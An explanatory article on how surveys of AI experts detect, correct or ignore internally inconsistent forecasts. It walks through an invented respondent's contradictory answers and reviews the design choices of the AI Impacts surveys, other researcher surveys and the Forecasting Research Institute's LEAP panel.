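# Questionnaire designs that detect or reduce inconsistency in expert AI forecasts

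## What an inconsistent forecast is and what a questionnaire can do about it

Much of what people know about expert opinion on the future of artificial intelligence comes from surveys. A research team asks hundreds or thousands of people who work on AI or study its economic effects to estimate when machines will reach certain milestones, how likely various outcomes are, or how fast the economy will grow if AI advances quickly. One of the largest surveys, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), drew answers from 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

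Most of these forecasts concern events decades away, so nobody can check them against outcomes yet. But a survey team can compare one person's answers with each other as soon as they arrive, and quite often the answers conflict. Survey designers have tried several ways of handling a conflict while the respondent can still explain what they meant. These range from ignoring the conflict to debating it for months.

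### When forecasts fit together

A person's forecasts are coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of logic and probability, and incoherent if they are not. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an exact definition. Probabilities for a list of events are coherent if 100% can be divided among all the possible futures so that every event gets exactly the probability the person stated. Coherent forecasters can still be badly wrong or disagree with each other about everything.

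Suppose an AI researcher called Nora fills in a long questionnaire in the autumn of 2023. Some of the numbers in this invented example are real. Early on, she has to give percentile forecasts for the year in which a robot will fold laundry as well as a shop employee. A percentile forecast is a value that the person thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. Nora enters 2030 as her 25th percentile and 2028 as her 50th, which gives the robot a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. These forecasts are inconsistent because a robot that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2030, so the probability for 2030 must be at least as high as the one for 2028.

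There are two classic ways to show that this is a real defect and not just untidy. One uses bets. By a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) restates, forecasts on a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can combine bets at those odds to guarantee a profit. Such a combination is called a "Dutch book". By her own numbers, Nora should pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the robot arrives by 2028, and should sell for 25 cents a ticket worth $1 if it arrives by 2030. Doing both leaves her 25 cents down. She stays 25 cents down if the robot arrives by 2028, because the two tickets cancel out, or after 2030, because neither pays. If it arrives in between, she owes another dollar.

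The other way uses scoring. Give each probability a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and add the penalties up. Now compare Nora with a rival who says 37.5% for both dates:

| When the robot arrives | Nora's penalty (50%, 25%) | Rival's penalty (37.5%, 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| After 2028, by 2030 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Later or never | 0.31 | 0.28 |

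The rival does better in every row. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten this way. Their result covers every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which people expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe.

We can't tell from this what Nora thinks, because only she knows. The rival forecast gives the robot no chance of arriving in 2029 or 2030, which she would probably find silly. More likely, she typed two years into the wrong boxes and meant 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030.

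### Harder cases to spot

Nora's next conflict comes from the two usual formats for questions about timing. A fixed-years question asks for the probability of a milestone by a given year, while a fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which the milestone has a given probability. Both give points on the same curve of cumulative probability over time, so a person's answers to the two should agree.

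The milestone this time is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-probabilities format, Nora answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A few pages later, in the fixed-years format, she gives 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Her chance of HLMI by 2043, 20 years away, is therefore 50% in the first format and 30% in the second.

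These numbers are the median answers in the 2023 AI Impacts data, as reported in Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). No participant gave both sets, because AI Impacts used only one format for each person, but the two halves of the sample differed in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away for one format and 34 years away for the other. In the preprint of the same article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said that they did not know whether either format was more accurate. A check can therefore establish that 50% and 30% conflict, but not which to keep.

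Nora next answers a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. She gives 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 years for 50% and 100 years for 90% (again the real medians, from the fixed-probabilities format). Her 50% date is therefore 2093 for FAOL, compared with 2043 for HLMI.

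HLMI entails FAOL because every occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. FAOL could come before HLMI, since people do some tasks that belong to no occupation, but it could not come later. Nora's probability for FAOL by any date should therefore be at least as high as her probability for HLMI by that date. But for 2043, she gives HLMI a 50% probability and FAOL no more than 10%. This is the same logical mistake as in the laundry example, where a narrower event is rated more probable than a wider one that contains it, but it is much harder to notice when the two events have different names and appear on different pages.

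Nora's last conflict is between her conditional forecasts, which each assume that a stated scenario happens, and her unconditional forecast, which assumes no scenario. She expects the US economy to grow 2% a year up to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.5% if it is moderate and 4% if it is rapid. She gives these scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Her unconditional forecast is 5%, but one of the three scenarios has to happen, and she doesn't expect growth above 4% in any of them.

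Her other answers imply a different number, the weighted average 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.65%. This is an implied forecast, meaning one that follows from a person's answers to other questions. The calculation is exact if Nora's growth figures are averages over what might happen, but only approximate if they are medians (50th percentiles). Either way, her overall forecast should be between 2% and 4%. With medians, for example, she gives at least even odds in every scenario that growth will be 4% or less, so she must give at least even odds to that overall. An unconditional answer of 3.5% would be less clearly inconsistent because it is within this range, but it would still be hard to reconcile with her scenario probabilities.

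### The 69-year gap

The HLMI and FAOL questions made this kind of problem well known. Grace and colleagues found that the combined 2023 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so the results don't show that any one researcher gave contradictory answers. They are still evidence about individuals, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and the two groups should hold similar views on average. If everyone would have put the two forecasts in the right order, the group results should have been in that order too. So if the entailment holds, some participants must have been disposed to give conflicting answers. The data cannot show how many, or whether they would have kept those answers after seeing the two questions side by side.

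Grace and colleagues say cautiously that HLMI "seems to" imply FAOL or something close to it. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, and that the FAOL question came after several others about particular jobs. The 2024 preprint adds that respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Respondents may also have read FAOL as machines actually replacing workers, although they were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption.

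Nora's HLMI forecast is, strictly speaking, conditional on science continuing without major disruption, so it could be consistent with her FAOL forecast if she thinks disruption is likely enough. To get from 50% down to 10% by 2043, she would have to think a major disruption before then at least 80% likely. Someone might believe that, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Small changes in wording can also remove the contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, a difference caused by how the question is worded. But it describes HLMI as machines carrying out most human professions as well as a typical human. Under that weaker definition, it would be consistent to forecast FAOL long after HLMI, since the remaining professions could take another century to automate.

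The gap matters because readers tend to see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later FAOL date.

### What a survey can do with Nora's answers

The least intrusive option is to record the conflict without telling Nora. The team finds it with a consistency check, a test that compares one person's answers with each other, and can then count such cases, report them or leave them out of the analysis. This takes none of Nora's time and doesn't influence her, but the team doesn't learn whether she mistyped, misread the question or meant her answer.

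The questionnaire can instead refuse the entry. In *An Evaluation of Different Design Options for Presenting Edit Messages*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Mockovak distinguishes hard checks from soft checks. A hard check blocks respondents until they change the answer, while a soft check points out a possible problem and lets the answer stand if they confirm it. A hard check suits Nora's laundry percentiles, because no possible belief matches what she typed. A hard check on her HLMI and FAOL answers, however, would force her to accept the survey team's view of how tasks relate to occupations. She could also pass the percentile check by typing any numbers in ascending order, whether or not she believes them.

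Soft checks are easy to overlook. Mockovak had 42 people copy prepared data into a web form about workplace injuries. They missed the soft message 40% of the times it appeared, compared with 21% and 7% for two hard ones. Position may explain part of the difference, because the soft message came near the start of the form and the hard ones near the end. The participants were also entering other people's figures, and an expert might pay more attention to a message about her own forecast. Still, if a team adds a soft check and sees few revisions, some experts may have missed the message rather than considered it and kept their answers.

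A third possibility is to show Nora the forecast that her other answers imply. The screen displays 2.65% next to her 5% for growth and shows how it follows from her scenario answers. For the milestones, it shows that 50% for HLMI by 2043 implies at least 50% for FAOL by then. She may not have known that the questions were connected, and now she can decide how to respond.

The team can also send Nora a reconciliation request, a message that sets out her conflicting answers and invites her to revise them. It can appear during the survey or come by email weeks later. A good request doesn't suggest which answer should change. Nora might move her FAOL date earlier, move her HLMI date later, or reply that she sees no conflict because running a hospital ward involves more than a set of tasks. That reply would be useful because it would show that the apparent error is a disagreement about definitions.

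The most demanding option is to show her a summary of the group's answers and let her reconsider her own in a new round. Delphi surveys do this over repeated anonymous rounds. This feedback may not address her contradiction, because her HLMI and FAOL dates are the group medians and she would see from the summary that both are typical.

Analysts can also adjust the numbers afterwards without asking her, for instance by moving them to the nearest coherent set.

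### Three kinds of cost

All of these designs except silent recording and later adjustment influence the respondent. The first drawback is bias, meaning that answers shift for reasons unrelated to what the person believes about AI. Nora may anchor on the 2.65% and type it in because it is on the screen. She may take the message about FAOL as a hint that the researchers would like an earlier date, and give one to please them. In a group round, she may move toward the median to conform.

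A less obvious bias comes from questioning only unusual answers. Suppose the survey asks respondents to check any growth forecast above 10%. One economist types 30 when he means 3, gets a message and corrects it. Another types 3 when she means 30 and gets no message, because 3% looks normal. Both made the same kind of mistake, but the survey caught only the one that made the results look more radical.

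Burden is the time and effort a design requires of respondents. Participation concerns the people a design loses: those who never start, which lowers the response rate (the share of invited people who take part); those who leave partway through (break-off); and those who drop out between rounds (attrition). The 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, took an estimated median of 16 minutes and paid respondents $50. Grace and colleagues report that 15% of the people they reached took part in the survey and 95% of those finished.

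Mockovak notes that many survey designers avoid hard checks because they fear frustrated respondents will abandon the form, though his own test did not measure whether they do. If the busiest experts or those with the most unusual views drop out, the remaining answers may be more consistent but less representative of the field.

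## The AI Impacts surveys: comparing groups instead of questioning individuals

In the AI Impacts surveys, Nora would have avoided most of her contradictions because she would never have been asked both of the questions involved. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues look for inconsistency by giving different people different versions of a question and comparing the groups' answers. Respondents are not told that their answers conflict with anything, and they don't have to reconcile them.

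### How the random split works

Each respondent gets a random selection of questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, for example, each person made forecasts for four out of 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry. The survey separately assigns a random half of respondents to fixed-years questions and the other half to fixed-probabilities questions. Respondents keep the same format for every milestone, "to reduce confusion".

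To test whether the format changes people's forecasts for HLMI, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves within each half and compares the averages. Because people were assigned to the halves at random, the two averages should be much the same if the format has no effect. If the gap is too big to be chance, the format must have caused it.

In 2023, the half of respondents who were asked fixed-years questions put HLMI 34 years away, while the other half put it 17 years away. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the format had affected answers to every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and that it had also had an effect in their pilot studies. Fixed-years questions produced later dates again in 2022.

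Another team found the same effect in 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, estimated that the fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts for human-level AI by 57%. That figure seems to be a mistake, since their coefficient is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43% shorter. They also warn that the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made, but it fits well with the AI Impacts results.

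### From groups to individuals

As with HLMI and FAOL, a format effect in the population doesn't show that any particular person is incoherent, but the group results can sometimes put a lower limit on how many people would contradict themselves. Adamczewski breaks down the 2023 answers about when machines could replace retail salespeople. Of the people asked about fixed years, at least a quarter gave this a chance of 30% or less by 2043. Of those asked about fixed probabilities, no more than about 15% put their 50% date later than 2043. Anyone who thinks the chance by 2043 is below 50% should put the 50% date after 2043, so if everyone would have answered both formats coherently, the second share should have been at least as big as the first. Sampling error aside, at least one person in ten would have contradicted themselves if asked both questions. The true share could be much higher, and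 the data don't show which people these are.

The same method works for questions about different events. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and another group for the chance that this happens because humans are unable to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second event and 5% for the first.

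The medians exaggerate this apparent mistake. Grace and colleagues report that 51% of people asked about the narrower event gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about the wider one. Many people choose round numbers, so this small gap was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With 661 and 1,321 people in the two groups, the gap could be due to chance, although the medians were in the same order in 2022.

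### What the team corrects without asking

The team can compare some answers within one person, because each respondent gives three points on the curve for each milestone. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as 40% within 10 years and 20% within 20 years. Grace and colleagues call such answers "logically impossible" and deleted 555 of them, about 3% of all milestone answers. In 2022 they deleted 92 answers from 38 people.

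They also deleted some answers that looked fine on their own. Someone who gives 20%, 30% and 50% for three successive dates may have a perfectly coherent view. But the numbers add up to 100%, so the person may instead have divided 100% among three periods. If the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, the team took this as a sign of continued misunderstanding and removed the answer. (The article's counts for both kinds of deletion differ between two passages, with 206 people in one and 196 in the other for falling probabilities.)

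The team kept other answers but edited them. If someone typed "2033" when the question asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It changed "never" to 100 million years. These guesses are probably right nearly every time, but respondents could have confirmed them in seconds while filling in the form.

Respondents also didn't see the curves that the team fitted to their answers. Adamczewski points out that they only typed numbers into text fields. The team used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Such errors matter little for the overall results, since Adamczewski got similar group forecasts with curves that matched every answer exactly. But each person's curve is an implied forecast, and some people would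 surely have rejected theirs.

The survey form prevented invalid answers to one question, which asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The team did not enforce arithmetic in this way for the milestone questions.

### Testing the questions first

AI Impacts puts more effort into preventing misreadings than into correcting them. Before a survey goes out, test respondents take it while explaining aloud how they interpret each question and work out their answer. If a tester wrongly assumes that three numbers should add up to 100, the team can rewrite the instructions before thousands of people see them.

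This catches errors that consistency checks can miss, since a person who misreads a question in the same way throughout may still give consistent answers. It also avoids influencing the real respondents, because only the testers have to explain their thinking.

But a pretest can help only if the team is willing to change the question. Question testing led Grace and colleagues to suspect that misreadings about physical work and adoption might explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Rewording the FAOL question to prevent these misreadings would have made the results harder to compare with earlier years.

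Testing also misses some problems. The team had used the questionnaire twice before, yet 206 people still gave falling probabilities. The team also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing progress or other inputs. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected they had misunderstood the question.

### Does the FAOL question guide people step by step?

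The question about full automation of labor comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first forecast when machines could take over the occupations of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that too. Finally, they give a date for all occupations.

This looks meant to guide people to a coherent answer. Full automation can't come before the automation of any single occupation, so the forecast for the last occupation sets an earliest date for FAOL. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate should find it easier to give a sensible date for all jobs.

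There are two reasons to doubt that the sequence works as a prompt in that sense. First, as Grace and colleagues describe it, the sequence doesn't show people their earlier answers or explain how these limit the next one. Second, the results are sometimes in an impossible order. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the 50% date 104 years away for full automation but 109 years away for automating AI researchers. AI research is an occupation, so the second date can't be later than the first. The difference is small for two fitted group forecasts, and respondents from Europe and North America had the dates in the right order, but the sequence still did not guarantee coherence, even between neighboring questions.

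The survey data also don't show how much the question order changed the FAOL forecasts, because order is only one of several differences between the FAOL and HLMI versions. Thinking through particular jobs first may well have led respondents to give later dates. To isolate the effect, the team would have to ask a random half of the FAOL group about full automation first and single occupations afterwards.

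Even if the sequence does help people think, it could widen the gap with HLMI, because the HLMI group had no similar sequence about difficult tasks. When people think carefully about only one of two related questions, their answers to that question can improve while the answers to the two questions become less consistent with each other.

### Who took part

For the 2023 survey, the team looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It found about 20,000, of which 18,459 worked. The 2,778 respondents (15%) took about 15 minutes each.

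The team first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The team also sent at least four reminders.

Most of the people who left the survey did so at the start; 492 opened it but answered nothing. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, compared with 73% in 2022. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. These are very good figures for a survey full of difficult forecasts, but they may be due to payment as well as, or instead of, the light design.

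They also provide little information about the 85% who never took part. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. A longer survey with messages about contradictions might worsen these imbalances, although AI Impacts hasn't tried one.

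### Is it a good design?

The best argument for comparing groups is that it measures the effect of question format without interfering with it. If the same people had answered both formats, many would have noticed the connection and adjusted their second answer to match the first. The survey would then have found less inconsistency, partly because people remembered their first answer. Using separate groups prevents this, and also prevents people from revising their answers to please the researchers.

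Giving each respondent only one format also keeps the survey short. Asking everyone for both would double the number of timing questions, and the team would have to drop other topics or accept a longer questionnaire.

To keep results comparable over time, AI Impacts reused almost all the questions from 2016 and 2022 in the 2023 survey. It even kept a mistake from an earlier survey, whose fixed-years question for HLMI asked about 40 years where the other questions asked about 50. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the gap between the two formats in 2023 was 17 years. A change in the mix of formats could therefore easily have hidden the shift or created a false one.

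However, the design is much better at finding inconsistency than at explaining it. After three surveys, Grace and colleagues still wrote that they did not know what caused the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Asking even fifty respondents about both milestones and having them explain any conflict might have revealed more about the cause than another thousand answers from people asked about only one.

The team's way of handling the format effect has a similar weakness. It averages the two formats with equal weight, which gives a 50% date for HLMI 24 years away. That is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which format is more accurate, but neither half of the sample gave that forecast, and there is no reason to think respondents would settle on it if they saw their answers in both formats. AI Impacts says that using several versions of a question mitigates the inconsistency. This makes the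 published result less dependent on one arbitrary choice of wording, but it leaves the respondents' views as inconsistent as before.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for the survey's main purpose of tracking opinion across a large field. They would matter more if the goal were to get the best possible forecast from each expert. A small random subsample of respondents could answer both versions and explain any differences between their answers, with little effect on the main survey.

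### The 2024 round

AI Impacts doesn't seem to have asked respondents to reconcile their answers in 2024. The FAQ mentions no such requests and describes all the surveys as very similar, apart from a few added questions, a wider pool of invited researchers from 2023 onward and small changes in how the team contacts people.

In 2024, the team added a link through which people could quickly say why they didn't want to take the survey. Only 12 people used it, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said one reason was that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve answers are too few to show why most people decline.

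The results of the 2024 survey have been slow to appear. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for newer surveys, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The FAQ still lists them as "coming soon", and it also mentions that the article on the 2023 survey had just come out in a journal, which happened in October 2025.

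### Asking the same people again

Two other surveys from this period had the same people answer related questions, so they could in principle reveal contradictions that the AI Impacts surveys could not.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave forecasts for HLMI that the team could match with their earlier ones. Each of them got the same definition and format as before, so the team could see how each person's forecast had changed over three years. A change does not by itself show inconsistency, because AI had advanced in the meantime and people should update their views when that happens.

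As a group, the 49 people moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. But the results were quite different for the two question formats. The 27 people with fixed-probabilities questions hardly changed their forecasts. Their median 50% date was 47 years away in 2016 and 40 years away in 2019, or roughly 2063 and 2059. Among the 22 people with fixed-years questions, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. If their views had stayed the same, it should have risen slightly, because 40 years from 2019 ends three years later than 40 years from 2016.

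The fixed-years group apparently became much more skeptical while the other group didn't, even though the formats were assigned at random. With so few people, this may be a coincidence (the p-values were 0.03 for the fixed-years group and 0.86 for the other). If it isn't, the format affects both people's initial forecasts and how those forecasts change.

The published survey text contains no reminder of respondents' 2016 answers, so they had no chance to explain why their answers had changed. But a reminder would probably have led some people to repeat their old number to appear consistent. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 12 responses from the newly invited researchers in which the probabilities did not rise over time. Like AI Impacts, they did this during the analysis.

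Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closer to testing coherence. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at three AI conferences, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. Every respondent forecast when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For 90% and 99%, respondents gave one forecast for AI systems working collectively and another for a single, broadly capable system.

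These five forecasts have to follow a certain order. AI can't do 99% of tasks before it can do 90%, and a single system can't reach either level before AI systems collectively do. The questions appeared on three pages, from the lowest share to the highest, which made at least the first of these rules easy to see. The answers for a 50% chance were:

| Share of tasks | Who does them | Median years away | Mean years away |
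|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AI systems collectively | 10 | 22 |
| 90% | AI systems collectively | 25 | 65 |
| 90% | A single system | 32.5 | 61 |
| 99% | AI systems collectively | 50 | 78 |
| 99% | A single system | 50 | 106 |

The medians are all in a possible order, but in the means the single system reaches 90% of tasks about four years before AI systems collectively do, which is impossible. If both means came from the same people, at least one person must have given the two dates in the wrong order. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded answers of more than 5,000 years, which they took to mean "never", and more people gave such an answer for the single system than for the collective. Someone could therefore be missing from one mean and still have a very late date in the other. One forecast of 1,000 years moves the mean of 150 answers by more than six years, so the reversal may not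 be due to incoherent answers.

The survey also asked two kinds of question about the share of tasks AI would be able to do. Respondents estimated the share in five and ten years, and the medians were 40% and 60%. On a straight line between those points, AI reaches 50% of tasks after seven and a half years. Asked directly when there would be a 50% chance of AI reaching that level, respondents gave a median answer of ten years. The two results are fairly close, especially compared with the AI Impacts format effect, although many individuals could still have given conflicting answers even if the medians matched.

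Gruetzemacher and colleagues found misordered or blank answers in seven of the 164 complete responses. They discarded the affected answers and do not report telling the respondents. The form required an answer to every question before people could continue, but it accepted a single number where three were required, and some respondents entered only one.

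## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: refusing impossible answers at entry

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to stop impossible answers from being submitted, whereas AI Impacts and the other teams described so far discarded them after the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has sent its members a survey roughly every month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years.

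*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and its first three surveys, or waves. In total, 339 experts completed at least one wave: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who forecast very accurately in past tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

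Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. People see background information, any past values, an explanation of percentile forecasts, and detailed rules for how the institute will determine the outcome. They type their forecasts or drag points on a chart, then write their reasons. Experts receive $166.67 per survey, or $2,000 for a full year.

Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute calculates with proper scoring rules. In principle this rewards coherence, since incoherent forecasts score worse than some coherent set whatever the outcome. The incentive is probably weak for questions about 2040. Murphy and colleagues also point out that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

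### What the form rejects

The form has two hard checks, which should reject values outside the possible range, such as a share of 120%, and percentile forecasts in the wrong order.

Suppose Nora joins the panel and forecasts the percentage of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. She enters 20% as her 25th percentile, 15% as her 50th and 30% as her 75th. The form refuses this because her 50th percentile is lower than her 25th, the same mistake as in her laundry forecast. If she swaps the first two numbers, the form accepts them. It would also accept 20% for all three, because the rule allows equal values. That forecast is coherent, but it gives at least a 50% chance to exactly 20%, which Nora is unlikely to believe.

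Some errors still get through because people can edit their forecasts for a short time and the form doesn't catch every invalid edit. Without asking the respondent, the institute moves out-of-range values to the nearest limit and removes the respondent's forecast for any question where the percentiles are out of order.

The institute also adjusts some forecasts that are numerically possible but make no sense for the question. For example, one question asks about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model had already solved 19% of them, so the institute raised any lower forecast to 19%. It also capped growth forecasts at 4,000 percentage points on a question about employment.

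Moving an impossible value into the allowed range is riskier than removing it. If Nora accidentally changes 25% to 250%, the correction turns her answer into 100%, which is possible but far from what she meant. The 19% floor on the FrontierMath question could also be wrong. A best score can't normally fall, but under the question's rules, the institute can lower or disqualify a score if a model may have trained on the problems. An expert who expected this could reasonably forecast less than 19%, and a soft check would have let them explain why.

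All these corrections together affect less than 1% of forecasts, while AI Impacts deleted about 3% of its milestone answers in 2023. We don't know how much of this difference is due to LEAP's entry checks, because no comparison group used the same survey without them. LEAP panelists were also paid more, had more time, answered different questions and received an explanation of percentiles. The LEAP figure covers only the errors that remained after the entry checks, and Murphy and colleagues don't report how many entries the form refused.

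### What passes

The published checks apply to one question at a time, so they can miss contradictions between questions. For example, the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question on the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. One version covered catastrophes from any cause and another covered only those caused by AI, so a respondent who gave the AI version a higher probability would be contradicting themselves.

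Suppose Nora gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 15% chance of one caused by AI, both assuming rapid AI progress. Each is a valid probability, but they can't both be right, because the first includes catastrophes caused by AI. None of the validation steps that Murphy and colleagues describe would catch this, although the institute may have added others since the early waves.

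The Forecasting Research Institute did compare the two answers afterwards, dividing each person's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Nora's ratio would be 150%, so this calculation would reveal anyone who, like her, put the AI risk above the total. The institute doesn't say in its summary whether anyone did.

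The group results are consistent. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and the figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts' forecasts are 2% by 2050 and 0.3% by 2030, apparently without assuming a scenario. Both are between the slow and rapid figures, as they should be. If those were the only two scenarios and medians combined like averages, the forecasts for both dates would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Many individual experts could still have contradicted themselves.

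LEAP has no published procedure for sending such conflicts back to respondents, although the institute used one in the economic survey reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

The written reasons make up for some of this. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a human baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many people who gave early dates also wrote that an AI win wouldn't mean much, partly because the test favors AI. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in this reading. Still, someone who expects AI to win on the test and humans to remain better at forecasting isn't contradicting themselves, and only the written reasons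 make that clear.

### Time, pay and dropout

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, slightly more than the 30 to 40 minutes the institute had told them to expect. At that rate, 12 surveys a year would take almost nine hours. The actual time is probably longer, because the timer stops when people leave the page to look something up. Fixing a refused entry should take only seconds, so experts presumably spend most of this time reading the questions and writing reasons.

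People are much less likely to join the panel than to answer a single short survey. The institute's lists for the four expert groups contained 4,013 names, and 280 of them (7%) completed at least one survey. By comparison, AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the people it reached. The panel's remaining experts joined in other ways, such as through recommendations.

The people who joined also differed from those invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 14% and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the main results hardly changed. The checks can't have caused much of the imbalance, since people decide whether to join before they see an error message.

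Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. The first figure seems too high, because LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report counts 277 experts, only 18% fewer than the 339 who completed at least one of the three surveys. Both percentages fit the whole panel, including the public, better than the experts alone.

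Later dropout seems to have been moderate. 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 completed the first, so at least 66% were still taking part nine months later. That is good retention for such a demanding panel, and it suggests that hard checks don't drive most experts away. But the pay may have kept people who would otherwise have left.

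### The 23% that wasn't a probability

The most serious known misunderstanding in LEAP involved numbers that no arithmetic check would have rejected. The first wave described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, ranging from a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in most areas. The survey then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what has happened.

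For the rapid scenario, respondents estimated a share of votes, and their average answer was 23%. The report originally presented this as a 23% chance of that scenario, and the news site Aigazine repeated it as "23% odds". A share of votes is not a probability, just as forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

Say Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 80% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. If it isn't, she expects 10% to choose it. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. She might instead report the share in the more likely case, which is 10%, or misread the question and enter her own probability of 20%. All three answers come from the same beliefs. Someone else could answer 24% while being certain that progress won't be rapid, because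 they expect the panel to be divided.

The form can require the shares for the three scenarios to add up to 100%, but this doesn't catch respondents who enter probabilities instead, because those also add up to 100%. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

The dispute began within four days of the report's release with a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Its author first objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which might push people toward higher forecasts. The point about vote shares came up a few days later.

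One of the report's authors replied that asking about the panel's future verdict makes it possible to score the forecasts and reward accuracy, and that adding more scenarios would have lengthened the survey and could have lowered the quality of the answers. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but not to report the votes as probabilities. By December 2, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also changed its launch post, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

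The correction fixed the description but couldn't show which question people had answered. If they had also been asked for their own probability of each scenario, the difference between the two numbers would have been much easier to notice.

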